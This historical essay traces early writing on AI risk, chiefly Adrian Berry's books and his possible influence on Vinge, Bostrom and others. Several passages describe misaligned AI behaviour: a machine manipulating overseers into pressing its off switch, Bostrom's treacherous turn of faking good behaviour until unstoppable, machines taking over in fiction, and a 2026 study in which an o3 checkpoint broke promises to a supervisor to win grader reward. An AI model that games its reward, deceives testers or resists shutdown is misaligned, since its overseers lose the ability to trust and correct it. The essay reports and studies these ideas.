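Designers could also try to make the machine indifferent to its off switch. Burden recounts a difficulty that Nate Soares and colleagues found with this. If shutting down scores less than carrying on, the machine has a reason to resist, and if it scores more, the machine has a reason to make people press the button. Setting the two scores equal can make bad gambles attractive. Suppose the machine expects to score 50 by working normally, and its designers fix the score for shutdown at 50. A gamble with a 10% chance of 100 and a 90% chance of nothing is normally worth only 10. But if the machine can provoke its overseers into pressing the button whenever the gamble fails, the gamble is worth 55, more than the machine expects from working normally.

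Bostrom combined these claims with the possibility of a fast takeoff, in which one project might get so far ahead that its machine could impose its goals on the world. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, doubts this because innovation is spread across many places and intelligence consists of many separate skills, with "no one place to improve it". If Hanson is right, other machines and institutions could restrain a bad machine. That would help less if developers had trained all the machines by similar methods and given them similar faults.

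Bostrom argued that testing a machine before release may not reveal whether it is safe, because of what he called the treacherous turn. A machine with the wrong aims has good reason to behave well while it is weak, and changes its behaviour only once people can no longer stop it. If a friendly machine and a treacherous one would both be certain to pass a test, a pass is no evidence of which one people have built. The idea had appeared long before in Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a self-improving program fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

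Bostrom divided the remedies into limiting what a machine can do and shaping its goals. Developers can limit a machine by isolating it, letting it only answer questions, or installing tripwires that shut it down. He thought such limits could work temporarily, but they face the difficulty Vinge raised, and a question-answering machine can do harm through its answers. Developers who shape a machine's goals have to succeed before it can resist correction, and it may follow their instructions in ways they didn't intend. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong warned that a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might entomb them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

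As an alternative, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody would then have to write down a complete list of human values, but the proposal leaves open how much people must agree before the machine acts. Brundage judged that none of the better options in Bostrom's book was detailed enough to build soon.

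### What training teaches a model to pursue

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to learn much as a child does, through positive and negative reinforcement. Developers now use a similar method on language models. An automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model may learn to do what the developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

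Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In a coding task, both then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job.

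The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for the early version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.

The invented documents were necessary because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A model that behaves well to earn reward falsely reassures its developers, as Bostrom feared, even if it isn't plotting anything. The method can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, and only the second resembles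 the machine in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

The result also bears on the hope that models will absorb good aims from human writing. The late version nearly always kept its promise when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so a failure to understand what honesty required does not explain its behaviour when it believed otherwise. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and versions without safety training are weak evidence about the model that OpenAI released. But the trend counts against the expectation that more training of this kind will bring good aims with it.

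### Did Berry miss the problem?

Berry does not discuss what goals such machines would have in his available writing, so a critic might conclude that he missed the alignment problem. The main worries were in print before his 1974 book, including in Good's papers of 1965 and 1970. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a superpower's computer takes control of the planet. In 1974, Julius Lukasiewicz also wrote that an ultraintelligent machine might take over and make the human race redundant.

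By 1983, when Berry published *The Super-Intelligent Machine*, there was more writing on how to control such machines. Good had written about designing an ethical machine, and Simons's 1983 book discussed laws to protect people from computers. *Mere Human Playthings*, a column that seems to date from June 1983, warned of "a computer takeover of the world" and compared computer researchers with the scientists who had built the atomic bomb.

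Good's lecture came out as an IBM research report and his 1970 paper in a journal of environmental studies, so neither was necessarily widely known. According to the 1983 column, hardly anyone, even among those most closely involved, had noticed the threat. A popular science writer could easily have missed the technical argument in 1974, though Berry, who wrote science fiction himself, had probably met the fictional version. An author writing a whole book about intelligent machines in 1983 would have had less excuse for missing it.

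A critic who claims that Berry overlooked the problem of control needs a text in which he should have raised it. His 1988 letter is a better example than the Bacon passage, which is about people who resist technology and describes a danger only to them. In the letter, Berry quoted the prediction that a machine could manage much of human affairs, which naturally raises the question of whose aims it would serve. He didn't address that question, but his quarrel with Huntbach was only about the power of machines.

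The one short letter therefore does not mention control, and the accessible text of the books is incomplete. The index of *The Super-Intelligent Machine* may show whether Berry discussed control, and its bibliography may show whether he listed Good. A library catalogue also records a bibliography on pages 199 to 205 of *The Next Ten Thousand Years*.

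## Whether Berry influenced later writers

Berry influenced a later writer if that writer would have written something different without him. Historians can't test this directly, so they have to look for evidence that the writer cited or thanked Berry, reused an idea or phrase too distinctive to have come from anyone else, or told an interviewer about reading him.

### Resemblance and borrowing

The wording of Julius Lukasiewicz's 1974 paper is distinctive enough to show that he drew on Good. In the passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces, Lukasiewicz wrote that the survival of man "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good had opened his 1965 paper with almost the same sentence, and "ultraintelligent machine" was his term.

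A shared idea is much weaker evidence of influence, because two writers can reach it separately or take it from a third. Berry argued in 1974 that countries which turn against technology lose, and Vinge argued in 1993 that a ban on automation would only let someone else get it first. But Cade had already made the argument in 1966 and applied it to thinking machines. Cade expected any major nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence to rise quickly to world domination, and thought this alone guaranteed that somebody would try to build one. Vinge could have got the idea from Berry, from Cade, or from living through the nuclear arms race.

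Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled the timeline in 2012, concluded that ideas about AI risk had mostly developed gradually as they passed from person to person over many decades.

Similar titles are no better as evidence of influence. Muehlhauser's *AI risk bibliography (draft)* includes Bill Hibbard's 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, whose title is the plural of Berry's 1983 title, but anyone writing on the subject might choose those words.

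### Links among the better-known writers

The links among the other four writers are much easier to document. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion and cited Moravec's *Mind Children* for the hardware trend on which Vinge based his own dates. He also reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years away from matching the brain's power.

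Moravec in turn knew Vinge's essay. His website had a copy, titled *Technological Singularity*, among the pages for his 1998 book. But the essay can't have been the source of his forecasts, because he had been making them since 1974.

Bostrom drew on Good, Moravec and Vinge. He discussed Moravec's retina calculation in his 1998 paper before giving his own higher estimate, and in *Superintelligence* he quoted Good's 1965 passage and cited Vinge's essay. Much of Bostrom's case also resembles what Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing for more than a decade. The two men are known to have been in contact, because Muehlhauser's bibliography lists a chapter on the ethics of AI that they wrote together and an earlier chapter that Yudkowsky contributed to a book Bostrom co-edited.

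Vinge's essay also shows how easily a writer can lose track of where an idea came from. He credited Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He clearly remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had said it, so he asked for help in his list of sources. If he had forgotten Good's name as well, the rule would have looked like his own.

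### Reference lists without Berry

None of the thirty entries in Vinge's reference list is by Berry. This is some evidence that Berry did not influence him, because Vinge cited popular writing freely. Nine of the entries are works of fiction, and others are popular books by Drexler and Freeman Dyson. When Vinge described how awareness of the coming change had spread from the 1960s to the 1980s, he cited two pieces of his own, a novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén, and Greg Bear's story "Blood Music". That description was the obvious place to mention Berry if he had helped to give Vinge the idea.

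Even so, the missing citation is only moderate evidence that Berry didn't influence Vinge. Suppose that Vinge, if he had learned something from Berry, would have had an even chance of citing him. The missing citation then halves the odds that he learned anything from Berry, for example from one to ten to one to twenty.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, also a well-known forecaster, included a long list of suggested readings in his 1999 book on machine intelligence. The list includes popular histories of computing and Isaac Asimov's robot stories, but nothing by Berry. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) came out five years after Berry's book on computers, so its bibliography (pages 197 to 201) is a good place to look next.

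Muehlhauser's timeline includes Good, Moravec, Vinge and Lukasiewicz's little-known paper, but not Berry. This omission is weaker evidence than Vinge's list, because Muehlhauser described the timeline as incomplete and left out works that only discussed whether AI was possible or tried to predict its arrival. That rule excluded Alan Turing's famous 1950 paper on machine intelligence and Bostrom's 1998 paper. It would also exclude a book by Berry that forecast intelligent machines without analysing the danger, even if the book had been widely read.

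The timeline also lists works for their new ideas rather than their influence, so a film could shape the public's picture of dangerous machines more than any academic paper and still be left out. One reader suggested adding *The Terminator* (1984) because it is what most people think of when they hear about AI risk. Muehlhauser replied that he couldn't think of any important new idea in it.

Muehlhauser's draft bibliography lists four works by Good, two by Moravec and Vinge's essay, but nothing by Berry. Muehlhauser generally included only works with an extended analysis of AI risk, though he made some exceptions among the earliest. Only eight entries date from before 1990, and he asked readers to tell him what he had missed. He compiled both lists at about the same time and on the same subject, so the second omission adds little to the first. He had searched well enough to find Good's 1959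 research report for IBM. Either he never came across Berry's books, or he found nothing in them that met his criteria.

### Berry's readers

Berry wrote for the public, so his influence may not appear in reference lists. SF Encyclopedia describes *The Next Ten Thousand Years* as "bestselling", though it gives no sales figure. The biographical entry *Berry, Adrian M. 1937-* lists reviews of it in the New Statesman and Library Journal, and of *The Iron Sun* in Time and The New York Times Book Review. Berry was also science correspondent for about two decades of a newspaper that sold more than a million copies a day, so more people probably saw his name in a week than have ever opened Good's 1965 paper.

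Berry's large readership gave him the opportunity to influence later writers, but most of what his readers got from him was about space. SF Encyclopedia notes that writers of hard science fiction, the kind that tries to respect known science, made much use of the topics of his books "in the 1970s and ever since". These topics were mostly in physics and speculative technology, and the entry names no novelist who took one from Berry. Some had been in circulation long before him. Dyson had proposed his sphere in 1960, and science-fiction writers had been writing about making planets habitable since the 1940s.

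The science-fiction writer Brian Aldiss reviewed Berry's 1974 book for the New Statesman. He enjoyed it "as a sort of science fiction" but found it too full of unexamined assumptions to work as factual speculation. Aldiss's best-known story about a machine mind, "Supertoys Last All Summer Long", had appeared in 1969, so Berry's book could not have influenced it.

Another reader was the science writer Matt Ridley, who reviewed a collection of Berry's newspaper pieces. He thought Berry strongest on astronomy and weakest where he became politically angry, including on the effect of technology on jobs. Ridley later wrote *The Rational Optimist* (2010), which defends economic growth against predictions of scarcity, as Berry's 1974 book had done. Ridley could have borrowed from Berry, but the economist Julian Simon had made the same case at length, and Ridley drew on his work.

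Popular writers could bring the subject to a large audience, as Arthur C. Clarke, the novelist who wrote *2001: A Space Odyssey* with Stanley Kubrick, did more than five years before Berry's first book on the future. In "The Mind of the Machine" (1968), Clarke explained Good's argument to Playboy's millions of readers. He thought that each generation of self-improving machines might last only a few months. He quoted Good by name as saying that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire, and that fire had once helped people keep the other animals at bay, but replied that this time people might be the other animals.

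Clarke also raised the problem of control, quoting the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who doubted whether people could control machines cleverer than themselves. Clarke complained that hardly any studies of computers and society had faced the question. He then asked what the best human population would be in a world run by machines, and noted that one possible answer was zero. *The Super-Intelligent Machine* may have brought similar ideas to British readers in 1983, but Clarke's essay shows that a popular writer could have done so fifteen years earlier.

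The only known testimony that Berry's writing on AI affected anyone comes from his son. Jonathan Berry, the fifth Viscount Camrose, was the British minister for AI from March 2023 to July 2024. In *Why Britain's AI minister isn't a tech bro*, Fraser quotes him as saying that he had been interested in AI since he was "quite a small boy", and that he must have read his father's book about it when he was about 11. His recollection is slightly off, since he was 12 or 13 when Cape published *The Super-Intelligent Machine*.

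He gave the book only part of the credit. He also told Fraser how much he had loved HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, for doing things none of the humans expected, such as reading lips. (HAL learns this way that the crew are planning to disconnect it, and then kills most of them.) He could also have picked up his father's enthusiasm at home, without opening the book.

As minister, Berry's son called the prospect of machines matching or surpassing people at intellectual work "a very serious risk", and thought the task was to find ways for AI systems to align their goals with human needs. According to Rembold's *Regulating AI in the UK*, he and his team launched the world's first government AI safety institute in November 2023. He did not trace any of this to his father. When he spoke to Rembold about his training, he credited his business-school classes with teaching him to apply logic to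 data. His testimony is good evidence that Berry's book helped to interest him in AI before he became a minister, but it doesn't connect Berry to the institute or to any later writer.

### What Berry had read

Good could also have influenced Berry. The bibliographies of Berry's 1974 and 1983 books are the best place to check. According to an Australian library catalogue, the one in *The Super-Intelligent Machine* is on pages 167 to 171. If either lists Good's 1965 paper, Berry probably knew about the intelligence explosion when he wrote his 1988 letter defending thinking machines, and chose not to mention it.

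If neither does, he could still have met the idea second-hand. Berry had studied modern history at Oxford and joined the Telegraph's science staff in 1968, the year of Clarke's essay and the release of *2001*. According to his son, he was "very, very keen" on *2001*, and Good had advised Kubrick on computers for the film. Berry's hobbies included chess, and Good wrote about chess programs. None of this shows that Berry knew Good's argument, but a science journalist with these interests had several chances to hear of it.

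Berry's love of the film is more useful on the question of danger, because it means he knew a famous story about a computer that turns on its crew, presumably well before 1988. If he left the danger out of his letter, he did so despite having met the idea.

Berry may also have borrowed from Moravec. In *The Next 500 Years* (1995), he predicted that people would store human personalities on computer disks and transfer them to other brains or to robots, making people in effect immortal, according to the summary in *Berry, Adrian M. 1937-*. Doug's short notice of the book does not mention this forecast. Moravec had described moving a human mind into a machine seven years earlier, in *Mind Children*. But Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956) already had a city that kept its citizens' minds in a memory bank and gave them new bodies, so we can't tell from the resemblance which of the two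 Berry had read, if either.
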